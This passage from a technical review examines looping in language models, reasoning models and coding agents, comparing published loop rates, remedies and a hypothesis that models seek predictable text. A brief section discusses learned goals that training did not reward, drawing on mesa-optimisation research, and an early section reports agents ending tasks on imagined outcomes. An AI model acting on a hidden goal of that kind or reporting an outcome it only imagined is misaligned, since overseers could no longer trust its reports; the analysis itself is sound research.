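An agent can also get stuck without repeating any tool call. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025) examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It describes three ways agents relied on their own reasoning instead of the environment. Some kept planning while doing little, some issued several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and some ended the task based on an outcome they had only imagined.

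Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10 for this tendency, without seeing whether the run had solved the problem. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Hard problems might cause both the long deliberation and the failures, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

OpenAI's o1 averaged a lower score with high reasoning effort (2.43) than with low effort (2.77). When o1 could make tool calls through its built-in format instead of writing them as text, its score fell to 1.05 and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The harness therefore seems to affect how readily a model acts, although the same change improved o1's result on another multi-turn benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

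This measure misses ordinary action loops because the judge's instructions give an agent that persistently retries similar configurations as an example of a score of 0, provided it waits for feedback between attempts. A program that looks for duplicate calls won't detect an agent that uses its whole budget on planning. These results are for models from early 2025, and the models used in agents since then have had much more training with tools.

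### Rerunning one stuck run

A developer can separate the possible causes by rerunning an agent from a point where it is already repeating itself and changing one thing at a time. Pipis and colleagues used the same idea when they had two models continue a chain of thought from just before a loop. For an agent, the developer must also restore the files, databases and open pages to their earlier state. The developer should use a copy of the environment, since repeating a call on a live service could send a second email or payment.

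Before changing the context, it is worth testing the program by replacing the model with a short script that returns a valid final answer. If the run still continues, the fault is in the program. If the run ends, something else caused the repetition, though a missing limit may have prolonged it.

The next step is to rerun the agent from the stuck state several times without changes, because an agent that samples its actions may escape the loop by chance. The developer can then use these runs as a baseline for three altered versions.

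| Change | If the repetition stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the repeated turns but keep the first | The copies in the context were helping to sustain it | The first attempt and its result are enough to restart it |
| Clarify the error message | The original message left out something the agent needed | The agent doesn't use the information, or can't act on it |
| Use another model | The first model contributed to it | Both models respond in the same way to this history or message |

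Suppose a coding agent has run a test forty times although a file is missing. Removing the last 39 attempts from its context, but keeping the first attempt and its error, would test whether the repeated attempts contribute to the loop. Removing all forty would restore the context in which the agent first decided to run the test, so it would probably run it again. Removing the 39 attempts also shortens the context, so a control version could replace them with varied, harmless steps of similar length.

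A clarified message should add only facts, such as the path of the missing file and the names of the files that are there. If it included an instruction to create the file, the agent might comply without understanding the problem, and the test would show only that the agent follows instructions. A clearer message may also fail for a legitimate reason, such as the agent lacking permission to create files.

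Results from the test with another model need the most caution. A more capable model might guess the missing path from other clues, so its success doesn't prove that the message was adequate. A model may also be more likely to depart from a history it didn't write, although models in *MIRAGE-Bench* often repeated a useless action even when the history came from another model.

With ten reruns of each version, a drop from nine runs that repeat to two is very unlikely to be chance. A drop from nine to six would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so more reruns would be needed. If two changes each help a little but work much better together, that would suggest that a vague message starts the repetition and the accumulated copies sustain it. No published study appears to make all three comparisons on the same stuck runs, so it is unknown how often each cause is the main one.

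### Limits on steps and spending

A step limit stops a loop whatever its cause, provided that it covers the whole run. Limits at different levels multiply. If an outer agent may take 20 turns, each turn may start an inner agent with its own 20 turns, and the program may try each model call three times, a single request can lead to 1,200 model calls. A limit on total spending catches this more reliably because it includes the cost of every call, at every level.

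Both limits stop an agent whether it is stuck or making slow progress, so a limit low enough to stop a loop early will also interrupt long tasks that would have succeeded. Limits on cost also do little to prevent cheap actions with serious effects. An agent could send a customer the same invoice 20 times for a few cents, so actions that can't be undone need a separate limit or a person's approval.

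### Detecting duplicate calls

Comparing each call with earlier ones finds many loops sooner. *DeLoop* reports that OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, marks an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Like other exact-match rules, this rule misses reworded searches. It also misses loops that alternate between different actions, because the repeats must be consecutive.

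Detecting a duplicate call also doesn't make the agent choose better. *DeLoop* tested Qwen3-8B with a program that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result. The model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program. The share of tasks it solved barely changed, at 25.3% with the program and 25.1% without it. Blocking avoids running the tool again, but the agent still uses a turn on the attempt.

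Gumaan found that telling small models not to repeat a failed call didn't make the call less probable. Blocking the exact call during decoding prevents it, but the model can still write a slightly different call with the same effect. Blocking also requires control over decoding, which users of commercial models may not have.

### Checking whether anything has changed

A harness can instead compare the environment before and after each step, for example by checking which files have changed and which tests pass. This catches reworded commands that change nothing. It would wrongly flag an agent reading through a large program, since reading changes no files, even when the task requires it. Counting newly opened files or new search results as changes reduces this problem.

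An agent can also keep changing files without making progress. For example, it might edit a line, see a test fail, restore the line and then make the same edit again. Comparing each state with all earlier states would reveal that it keeps returning to the same two versions. But if it adds a useless comment each time, every state is new, and only a check tied to the goal, such as the number of passing tests, would show that it is stuck.

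### Starting with a fresh context

An agent's history can encourage both errors and repetition, so starting again with less of it may help. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when given only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But a coding agent that no longer has a record of which fixes failed may try them again.

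Experiments show that deleting or summarising an agent's history can make it repeat itself more. In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed attempt before a retry produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the ordinary transcript, without changing how many tasks the models solved. Under greedy decoding, this happens because the same context produces the same call. In *DeLoop*, summarising the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%, and summarising at 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%.

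A fresh context should therefore include a record of what went wrong, preferably without the exact wording of the failed call. Gumaan had the harness replace each failed call with a short description, generated from the tool's error data, giving the tool's name and the error type. This removed 76% of the increase in the call's probability and almost eliminated exact repeats under greedy decoding.

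Keeping a record of past actions doesn't always prevent loops, though. *DeLoop* reports that Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when lists of past actions were added to its summaries. In a quarter of runs with ordinary summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

### Training the agent to choose differently

For that reason, *DeLoop* changes the model instead of its context. Whenever an agent repeats a call and gets the same result, the method marks the call as rejected and marks the agent's first later action that breaks the loop as preferred. It then trains the model on these preference pairs, without requiring labels for whether the agent solved the task.

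With summarised histories on CodeGym, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while it solved about as many tasks as before. The larger Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The program and the tool messages stayed the same, so the models' own choices must have contributed to these loops.

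The loop rates somewhat exaggerate the improvement, since a run of five steps has fewer chances to contain a repeat than a run of 15. But the trained model did become more selective, and the share of its repeated calls that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. The benefit was smaller on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments that the training data did not include. A version trained on a wider mix of tasks reduced the loop rate there from 96.5% to 83.5%, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

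## Comparing reasoning loops with base-model repetition

The two most detailed studies of looping in reasoning models disagree about whether the problem is new. *Circular Reasoning* calls it a "distinct failure mode", different from the repetition of earlier models, and describes the text a model has already written as a logical premise for writing the same text again. Pipis and colleagues see it as a return of the repetition found in base models, caused by errors in learning and by the backtracking in reasoning data.

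How reasoning loops differ from base-model repetition affects which remedies should work. Removing duplicated text from the training data is an established way to reduce repetition in base models. *Circular Reasoning* argues that this remedy doesn't work for reasoning loops, because the looping steps carry meaning and a filter for repeated word sequences doesn't catch them.

### What "distinct" could mean

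The idea of text as its own premise fits some statement loops well. Each time Qwen3-32B found two solutions to the truth-teller puzzle, it concluded that there must be a mistake and started over. When a base model keeps writing "I love oranges", each copy makes the next one more probable but gives no reason for it.

Numerical loops don't fit the idea of a circular argument, because a string of decimals isn't a premise for anything. *Circular Reasoning* attributes them to repeated digits filling the recent context, which is much like the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in a base model. In its review of earlier work, the paper also traces looping in reasoning models back to "classic neural text degeneration". Its claim to novelty therefore mainly concerns how statement loops begin.

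Researchers could test that claim by taking a model that is stuck in a loop and replacing its last few rounds with paraphrases that share few words but reach the same contradiction. The loop should continue if the content is driving it and stop if the wording is. The published evidence shows only that sentences with similar meanings recur before the wording starts to repeat.

*Know When to Stop* (2026), a later paper on reducing overthinking, doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. It groups the loops from both studies under one repetition signal and tracks hedging, abandoned approaches and self-contradiction separately. Grouping them is reasonable for training, since a loop wastes tokens whatever its cause. The paper also cites a study of cases in which longer reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In over 67% of those cases, the model openly reconsidered before it abandoned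 its approach, so expressions of doubt also accompany failures other than loops.

### Rates by training stage

If reasoning training adds a new kind of loop, that kind should be rare in models without such training. LoopBench allows a direct comparison, because *Circular Reasoning* ran it on three base models, five instruction-tuned models and twelve open reasoning models. The table gives the lowest and highest rate in each group. (The paper's tables abbreviate the numerical rate as DLN and the statement rate as SLN, while its text uses NLR and SLR.)

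| Temperature | Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Base | 16.57–38.86% | 0.86–8.28% |
| 0.1 | Instruction-tuned | 15.14–51.43% | 0.00–7.43% |
| 0.1 | Reasoning | 15.86–44.57% | 7.07–61.43% |
| 0.6 | Base | 13.52–20.57% | 0.19–2.05% |
| 0.6 | Instruction-tuned | 17.90–24.95% | 0.00–2.86% |
| 0.6 | Reasoning | 9.14–29.90% | 4.29–44.86% |
| 1.0 | Base | 9.14–19.86% | 0.29–6.00% |
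| 1.0 | Instruction-tuned | 5.71–18.86% | 0.00–2.57% |
| 1.0 | Reasoning | 3.14–38.86% | 0.43–9.00% |

At temperature 0.6, the median rate of numerical loops is almost the same in all three groups: 20.57% for base models, 19.04% for instruction-tuned models and 19.00% for reasoning models. But every reasoning model has more statement loops than any base or instruction-tuned model, even Qwen3-32B, which has the fewest of the reasoning models.

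The separation disappears at temperature 1, where the base model Gemma-2-27B has more statement loops than ten of the twelve reasoning models. Between temperatures 0.1 and 1, the median rate of statement loops in reasoning models falls from about 24% to 2%, while the median for numerical loops falls only from 27% to 16%. In the two Phi-4 models, numerical loops roughly double. The sampling settings also allowed the models to choose among more tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature alone may not account for these changes. But the two kinds of loop respond differently to the same settings, which is a reason to doubt that they have one cause.

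Some of the models share a pre-trained network, and comparing them removes many other differences. These are the rates at temperature 0.6, with the reasoning version second:

| Models compared | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base and reasoning | 20.57%, 18.86% | 1.71%, 10.43% |
| Qwen3-14B, base and reasoning | 20.57%, 21.99% | 0.19%, 5.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.91%, 16.86% | 2.86%, 24.57% |
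| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.90%, 19.14% | 0.00%, 37.14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.76%, 14.00% | 0.57%, 36.00% |

Statement loops are at least six times as common in the reasoning version of every pair, while numerical loops show no consistent change.

The researchers also tested six commercial services with and without their reasoning mode. For Doubao, Qwen-Plus and MiMo, the mode is a setting in the request, so these tests come closest to changing only whether the model reasons at length. With reasoning on, all six services produced more statement loops, and five produced fewer numerical loops. The increases in statement loops were small. The rate rose from 1.37% to 4.86% for MiMo-V2-Flash, but only from zero to 0.29% (two of 700 problems) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

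Pipis and colleagues found a similar contrast on AIME problems under greedy decoding. The instruction-tuned Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rarely looped, while their reasoning counterparts, Phi-4-reasoning and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, looped in 43% and 76% of responses. Two other instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, looped too, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. The researchers didn't test any base models, so their view that an old problem has returned relies on earlier studies for evidence that base models looped.

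### Length, limits and counting rules

Reasoning models write much longer responses, and this alone could produce a large gap in loop rates. Suppose every model had a 1% chance of entering a loop in each 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token answer would then loop 1% of the time, and a 20,000-token chain of thought about 18% of the time. Neither study reports loops per token written.

Output length is less likely to fully explain the LoopBench result. A numerical loop counts only if the repeated digits exceed 500 tokens, and base models produced as many of these loops as reasoning models. Base models therefore evidently wrote long outputs on at least some arithmetic problems. They may still have written much less on the logic puzzles, where a model is more likely to repeat whole sentences.

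Reasoning training also teaches models to write more, and a model that keeps checking its work has more chances to get stuck. Comparing loop rates per token would show whether this training makes each step riskier or only adds steps, but users care about how often a whole response gets stuck.

The AIME comparison also used different loop thresholds and token limits for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Because instruction-tuned models write shorter responses, Pipis and colleagues counted a loop in them after a 30-token sequence appeared 10 times instead of 20. This looser rule should make these models appear to loop more, so it can't explain why they looped less. Their lower token limits have the opposite effect, because they make loops of long passages harder to detect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct could write only 3,000 tokens, so a passage that appears ten times can't be longer than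 300 tokens, compared with 1,500 for the reasoning models. Phi-4 could write 14,000 tokens, so its longest detectable passage is 1,400 tokens. The looser rule and the lower limit nearly cancel out for Phi-4, which makes its comparison the most convincing of the four.

Base models may repeat sentences more often than their low rates of statement loops on LoopBench suggest, because all the open models ran with a repetition penalty and some random sampling, both of which suppress ordinary repetition. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, the base model Pythia-1.4B fell into a repeating cycle after 82.5% of ordinary sentence openings, under greedy decoding with a limit of 300 tokens. Base models may also respond to LoopBench's long instruction by writing something other than a solution.

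The rules differ as well. That study accepts a cycle of more than one token that repeats at least twice, while *Repetition Neurons* requires a ten-token sequence to appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. A response could meet either rule and still fall far short of the 20 appearances that Pipis and colleagues require for reasoning models. Comparing the published rates for base models and reasoning models therefore gives little evidence about which kind loops more.

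A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model on the same reasoning traces, but with the backtracking and restatements edited out for one copy. If backtracking text brings loops back, the copy trained on the edited traces should loop less over the same number of tokens.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Most of the reasoning models in these comparisons were trained to imitate another model's text. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, so comparing the two shows the effect of that round. On AIME problems under greedy decoding, the looping rate was 43% for Phi-4-reasoning and 45% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In the main comparison by Pipis and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped slightly more under all five versions of the rule for counting loops.

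On LoopBench, the small difference is in the opposite direction for statement loops, which fell from 33.43% to 29.57% at temperature 0.1, from 13.43% to 12.00% at 0.6 and from 9.00% to 7.07% at 1.0. The total rate at temperature 0.6 hardly changed (41.24% and 41.90%). Together, these figures suggest that this round of training had little effect on loops.

The gap is larger between two models of the same size that were trained differently. QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, looped in 4% of its greedy AIME responses, compared with 37% for the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On LoopBench at temperature 0.6, QwQ-32B had statement loops at a rate of 5.77%, compared with 36.00% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This fits the idea that a model learns more easily from its own attempts than from a stronger model's text. But the two models also differ in their data and amount of training. The distilled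 R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with a quarter of QwQ-32B's parameters, has almost as few statement loops (6.29%). QwQ-32B also had more numerical loops than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at 24.29% compared with 14.00%.

Liquid AI's small reasoning model looped much less after reinforcement learning, but the company also penalised repetition for part of that stage. No published comparison varies only the penalty, so it remains unclear how much rewarding correct answers reduces looping by itself.

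### The dispute about size

*Circular Reasoning* found no significant correlation between looping and model size or distillation, and infers that looping is caused by how models generate text rather than by limited capacity. Pipis and colleagues argue instead that larger models loop less because they make fewer errors in learning. Counting the two kinds of loop separately removed much of this conflict at temperature 0.6, and the rates at the other temperatures show how well that pattern holds.

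| Family and temperature | Statement loops at 7–8B, 14B, 32B | Numerical loops at 7–8B, 14B, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 0.1 | 61.43%, 45.14%, 45.43% | 30.64%, 30.43%, 21.43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 0.6 | 44.86%, 37.14%, 36.00% | 17.14%, 19.14%, 14.00% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.0 | 3.86%, 2.14%, 2.15% | 14.86%, 12.86%, 11.43% |
| Qwen3, 0.1 | 10.28%, 7.14%, 7.57% | 25.29%, 29.57%, 33.43% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 10.43%, 5.43%, 4.29% | 18.86%, 21.99%, 26.43% |
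| Qwen3, 1.0 | 2.14%, 1.28%, 0.86% | 8.57%, 13.43%, 18.00% |

The smallest model has the most statement loops in all six rows. Most of the improvement comes between the smallest model and the next, and doubling the size again changes little. This pattern helps reconcile the table with the AIME results, where the largest drop was from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion. LoopBench has no results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it leaves out the range where size seems to matter most.

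A correlation across all the models can miss this pattern, because loop rates differ far more between families than between sizes. At temperature 0.6, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has statement loops on 6.29% of problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is four times as large, has them on 36.00%. How a model learned to reason evidently matters more than this difference in size. Within a family, though, statement loops decline as size increases, which supports Pipis and colleagues.

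Numerical loops do not support their account in this way. These loops become more common as model size increases in Qwen3, at every temperature, but tend to become less common in R1-Distill-Qwen. Larger Qwen3 models may loop more because they more often carry out the long calculation as instructed, and so reach the stretch of digits where a loop can start. Counting how many digits each model writes correctly before it loops would test this.

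### Repetition when a model runs out of facts

An impasse in a chain of thought resembles a situation that Ivgi and colleagues set up for models without reasoning training. They wrote 95 questions with short lists of well-known answers and asked for more answers than exist. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Once a model has used up the correct answers, it has to stop, invent an answer or repeat an earlier one. The researchers labelled each item as correct, false or a repeat.

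When the base model Pythia-12B listed answers, it almost always gave correct ones first, then false ones, then repeats. This order differed from chance in every combination of model and dataset tested. Random sampling produced fewer repeats, but more false answers and fewer correct ones.

Larger Pythia models repeated themselves less and gave more false answers. On questions about people who don't exist, false answers made up about 15% of the output of models with under a billion parameters and more than 30% for larger ones. When the prompt didn't specify 25 answers, repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 between smaller and larger Pythia models, and false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. More pre-training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after only a few billion training tokens, but later gave more correct and more false answers.

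These results weaken one argument for treating reasoning loops as new. *Circular Reasoning* emphasises that semantic repetition comes before verbatim repetition, but base models can show the same order. Ivgi and colleagues had models write biographies, and in one of them the model listed an actress's shows again in slightly different words before it began copying whole sequences. They also measured variety by dividing the number of distinct tokens by the length of the text. Wikipedia articles scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while text from weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. The decline was gradual, with no clear point at which the repetition began.

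The study may also help explain how a model can go from high entropy before a statement loop to very low entropy inside it. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a model can lack the knowledge it needs and still give one token a very high probability once it has settled on a way to continue.

More training and instruction tuning made models repeat themselves less in these experiments, but reasoning training seems to make them repeat themselves more. One possible reason is length, since repeats came late in each output and reasoning models write far longer outputs. Another is that reasoning training discourages a model from inventing an answer and encourages it to check again, so a model with nothing better to try would restart instead of hallucinating. Both explanations are untested, because Ivgi and colleagues tested no reasoning models and counted repeated facts rather than endless loops.

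### The same repeated text from two prompts

The comparison so far has assumed that base-model repetition is a single phenomenon. Mahaut and Franzon tested this by making a model produce identical repeated text in two ways. They took 16,000 sentences from a large text collection, cut each to its first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue it greedily. The openings that led to repetition became the natural prompts. For the second set, they showed the model each repeated passage twice with no other text, and it continued copying. Because the repeated text was the same in both cases, it couldn't explain any difference inside the model.

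In the natural case, the model was confident in the repeated passage from the beginning. With the pasted copies, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repetition. The attention heads involved differed partly between the two cases, but two heads were active in both. During natural repetition, these two peaked only at the second cycle, when the text already contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts natural repetition and that the copies then trigger a general copying behaviour. Both heads contributed less after the second cycle, so they are unlikely to sustain a long loop by themselves.

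The difference in confidence is weaker evidence for two mechanisms than it first seems, because a model with a single mechanism would also be less confident in the first copy of a pasted passage. The passage often begins mid-sentence, with nothing before it to make its words likely. A natural prompt supplies a topic and a style, and the researchers kept only prompts that led to a repeat. The measurements of attention heads don't establish whether there are two mechanisms either, because the researchers estimated which words each head made more likely without switching any heads off.

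The paper also compares how the two kinds of repetition respond to nucleus sampling. Given a natural prompt, a line advertising a film download, the model repeated a similar line about *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. With a nucleus share of 0.2, it repeated a line about another film, and with the full distribution it stopped repeating. When the prompt consisted of copies of the *Mortal Kombat* line, the model kept repeating that line at all three settings. The results section generalises from such cases that induced repetition keeps its exact wording. However, the discussion section describes the repeated words as changing while the pattern stays, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

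The two cases became more alike as repetition continued. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, both relied on the same two heads, whose activity jumped at the second cycle. It also repeated itself most often, after 98.9% of the openings, compared with 82.5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. As with statement loops, increasing model size reduces repetition only up to a point.

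If reasoning loops work the same way, both positions are partly right. Reasoning training would add new ways to begin a loop, such as restarting at an impasse, and an older copying tendency would take over once the wording repeats. The evidence that reasoning models share this second stage is indirect, because Mahaut and Franzon studied only base models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers could easily apply their method to a reasoning model by taking a passage that it repeats in a real trace, pasting copies into an empty context, and comparing the model's activity in the two cases from the first copy to the hundredth.

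### Four kinds of repetition side by side

Agents' action loops overlap only partly with the other three kinds. A model that copies its last failed call may be showing the same tendency as a base model that copies a sentence. But a program that retries without a limit would repeat its request even if its model never repeated anything. The table lists the best-supported explanation and remedy for each kind and marks where evidence is missing.

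| Kind | Trigger | What keeps it going | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model repetition | Greedy decoding of predictable text; running out of facts | Each copy makes the next more probable; copying heads and repetition neurons explain only part of this | Random sampling; training that penalises or hides repeats |
| Statement loops | A hard step or an impasse, with an easy restart available; restart tests cover only two traces | Certainty rises as copies accumulate; **no evidence** from disabling parts of the network during a loop | Higher temperature; training on the token that starts the copy; **no evidence** yet on adding hints at hard steps |
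| Numerical loops | Long runs of repeating digits in example traces; **no controlled evidence** | The same rise in certainty; **no evidence** from disabling parts of the network | An inserted instruction to conclude; higher temperature helps less; **no separate evidence** on training |
| Agents' action loops | Retries without a limit, uninformative replies or a shortened history; **no evidence** on which is most common | Copying of earlier calls in small models; mixed evidence in larger ones | Limits on steps and spending; a record of failed attempts; training on repeated calls |

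## Testing whether a looping model is seeking predictable text

Hard steps and self-reinforcement explain loops through the probabilities a model has learned. Another possible explanation is that the model has a goal, because training to predict text might lead it to value accurate prediction for its own sake. When it generates text, it writes the tokens it is predicting, so it could make its predictions more accurate by writing predictable text. Deep in a verbatim loop, the next token is almost certain, so looping would achieve this goal almost perfectly. If this were right, one cause could explain repetition in base models, reasoning models and agents.

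### Who has proposed it

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, listing "an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy" among the things an advanced language model might be. Such an agent might accept a poor prediction at one point to make later ones easier. The paper raises this possibility for models with at least human-level abilities and doesn't use it to explain loops. Most of the paper instead assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can without considering later ones.

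No published work appears to argue that today's models loop because they value predictable text. *Circular Reasoning* describes a stuck model as "unwilling to terminate", but its experiments measure attention and certainty and don't test for a goal.

An agent that valued accurate prediction would gain from a loop only if it counted a prediction as correct whenever the predicted token appeared, even if it had written the token itself. If it instead compared its predictions with what people would have written, it would do badly by repeating a sentence a hundred times, because people rarely do that.

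That agent would loop far more than real models do. Suppose ordinary reasoning has 0.5 bits of surprise per token, and entering a loop requires an odd sentence with 20 bits. With 10,000 tokens left, the loop would avoid about 5,000 bits of surprise, so the agent should start one in the first few lines of almost every response. If real models do seek predictable text, their preference for it must therefore be weak, extend only a short way ahead or compete with other goals.

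### The dark room

Critics have raised a similar problem for the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory of brain function, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. They object that an animal could then do best by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answer that surprise depends on what the animal expects.

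*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states this reply formally. The theory concerns H[S|m], the long-run surprise of states S given the animal's model m, rather than H[S], the variability of those states. Evolution and experience give most animals a model in which they eat and stay warm, so a long stay in an empty room would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out, however, that a bat might expect the dark.

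Some critics find this reply unsatisfying. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several concerns, including whether anyone can specify which surroundings an animal will seek and whether such a general theory has any empirical content. If researchers infer an animal's expectations from its behaviour, they can explain any behaviour by appealing to those expectations. The loop hypothesis has the same weakness if its supporters can adjust the strength of the preference to fit any loop rate.

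For a language model, at least, researchers can read the expectations directly from its probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned high probability to repetitive text, so a loop is predictable for the model, as the dark room is for its occupant. Yet when they sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, only 0.22% of passages ended in a loop. Both results are possible because a few repetitive texts can each be more probable than any single varied text, while varied texts together hold nearly all the probability. Greedy decoding selects the repetitive texts, but it is a rule in the surrounding program, not a goal of the model.

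### The argument from training

In next-token training, the text is fixed before the model sees it. For a text x₁, x₂, …, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where q is the model's probability for each true token. Changing q at one position has no effect on which tokens come later. Suppose that a text continues with A half the time and B half the time. After A the next token is certain, and after B it is one of 16 equally likely tokens, which costs 4 bits. A model might favour A because it leads to easier text, but this would only increase its loss:

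| Probability given to A | Average loss on first token | Average loss on second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 90% | 1.74 bits | 2.00 bits | 3.74 bits |
| 99% | 3.33 bits | 2.00 bits | 5.33 bits |

If training instead scored the model on text it wrote itself, the model could always write A and reduce the total to zero. Training that rewarded a model for confidence in its own text could therefore encourage loops, but ordinary next-token training doesn't reward that.

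The Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pre-training "consequence-blind" because the training data don't depend on what the model does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass* likewise argues that training gives a model no incentive to write improbable tokens that make later ones easier to predict.

Training rewards some preparation for later tokens. As the Alignment Forum post explains, later positions use earlier computation through attention, so training can shape that computation to help later predictions, even if this makes the next prediction somewhat worse. A likely example is the attention head that marks each token with the one before it, which induction heads rely on. But this only prepares the network to predict text that it cannot change.

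The post also notes that the argument doesn't hold when models train on AI-generated text. For instance, if a model's own loops entered its later training data, they would make that data easier to predict. Ordinary distillation is less of an exception, because the student model can't influence what its teacher wrote.

In reinforcement learning, the model's choices do affect the text that follows. A loop that prevents an answer earns no reward for correctness, so this training should discourage it. But the training may encourage a milder form of predictability. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model using a chain of thought has to split a question into parts it can solve more easily. Rewards for correct answers could strengthen a habit of choosing steps the model can carry out reliably, and that habit might persist where it no longer helps.

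### What training could still leave behind

A model could have a goal that training didn't reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a model needs some machinery for long-term planning to predict people, who plan ahead, and that reinforcement learning could repurpose that machinery for the model's own choices.

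Next-token training limits where a preference for predictable text could survive. The network computes its probabilities the same way in training and in use, so if it favoured easy continuations in ordinary text, it would also do so during training, and the loss would penalise it. A preference could more easily persist in contexts unlike the training text, such as a long and confused chain of thought. Errors in learning are also most likely in those contexts, so a loop there is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

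Model size is another difficulty. The possibility that Hubinger and colleagues describe concerns very capable models, but small models generally have more verbatim loops than larger ones in the same family. A simple preference for predictable text might not require much capability, but anyone proposing it would have to explain why it weakens in larger models.

### Predictions and findings

Both accounts predict that a model in a loop will be nearly certain of its next token, so observing that certainty can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ more on when loops begin, what happens just before, and whether a model returns to a loop after an interruption.

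If a model loops because it prefers predictable text, it should loop on easy problems as well as hard ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on both, but about four times as often on hard AIME problems. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems, which seems to be evidence for such a preference.

In the Phi-4 result, many loops began after the model had found the answer. A model that valued predictable text but put the answer first might behave this way, but it would have good reason to deliver the answer before looping, and these models often got stuck while announcing it. The other explanation is that closing the chain of thought was itself a hard step. Researchers could test this by having the program close the chain of thought as soon as the answer appears. If closing it is the hard step, most of these loops should disappear. If the model prefers predictable text, loops should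 often reappear in the final answer.

If a model prefers predictable text, it should also steer towards it before the loop begins. *Circular Reasoning* found that words marking uncertain points were most frequent just before verbatim repetition. In the two AIME traces that Pipis and colleagues examined, the model's confidence looked fairly normal when the final loop began and rose only afterwards. These findings are evidence against such steering but don't rule it out, because a model that planned ahead might accept some uncertainty to reach a loop.

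The graph task offers stronger evidence, at least for a small network. On the hard graph, the network went back and forth between the start and the root. If it spread its probability as the proposition predicts, its next step was much less certain at the root than at the start. The training walks also allowed it to stay at the start and avoid the harder choice at the root. Instead, it returned to its most uncertain point in every cycle, which doesn't fit with seeking predictability.

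On the easier graph, the two smaller networks gave too much probability to the jump back to the start. This looks more like steering, but the largest network didn't do it, which suggests that the excess came from limited capacity.

A model that strongly prefers predictable text should still loop when it samples from all tokens at temperature 1, because this leaves its probabilities unchanged. Under these conditions, GPT-2 Large's text looped no more than human writing. Loops also largely disappeared at high temperature when the reasoning models worked on AIME problems, although the models' default sampling settings may have excluded some unlikely tokens. Numerical loops persisted at temperature 1 on LoopBench, but many of those tasks require long strings of digits, and some of the correct answers repeat.

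Finally, a model that prefers predictable text should return to looping after an interruption. Xie and colleagues found that some responses looped again after their program cut out the repetition. Liquid AI found that new loops could begin at other tokens after training had suppressed the old ones. Learned probabilities can also explain these returns, because the hard step remains and some of the earlier repetition may still be in the context. *Circular Reasoning*, however, found that most looping responses finished their chain of thought after an instruction to conclude was inserted.

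### An experiment on existing loops

A more decisive test of the last prediction would remove both the repetition and the difficulty. In the problem about six two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B never worked out that the last word can contain G only if no two of the letters H to L are paired together. Researchers could cut the trace before its first semantic loop, add this fact to some copies, and have the model continue each copy many times.

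| Text before the restart | If learned probabilities cause the loop | If the model prefers predictable text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition kept, fact missing | Loops often | Loops often |
| Repetition removed, fact missing | Often loops again at the hard step | Often loops again |
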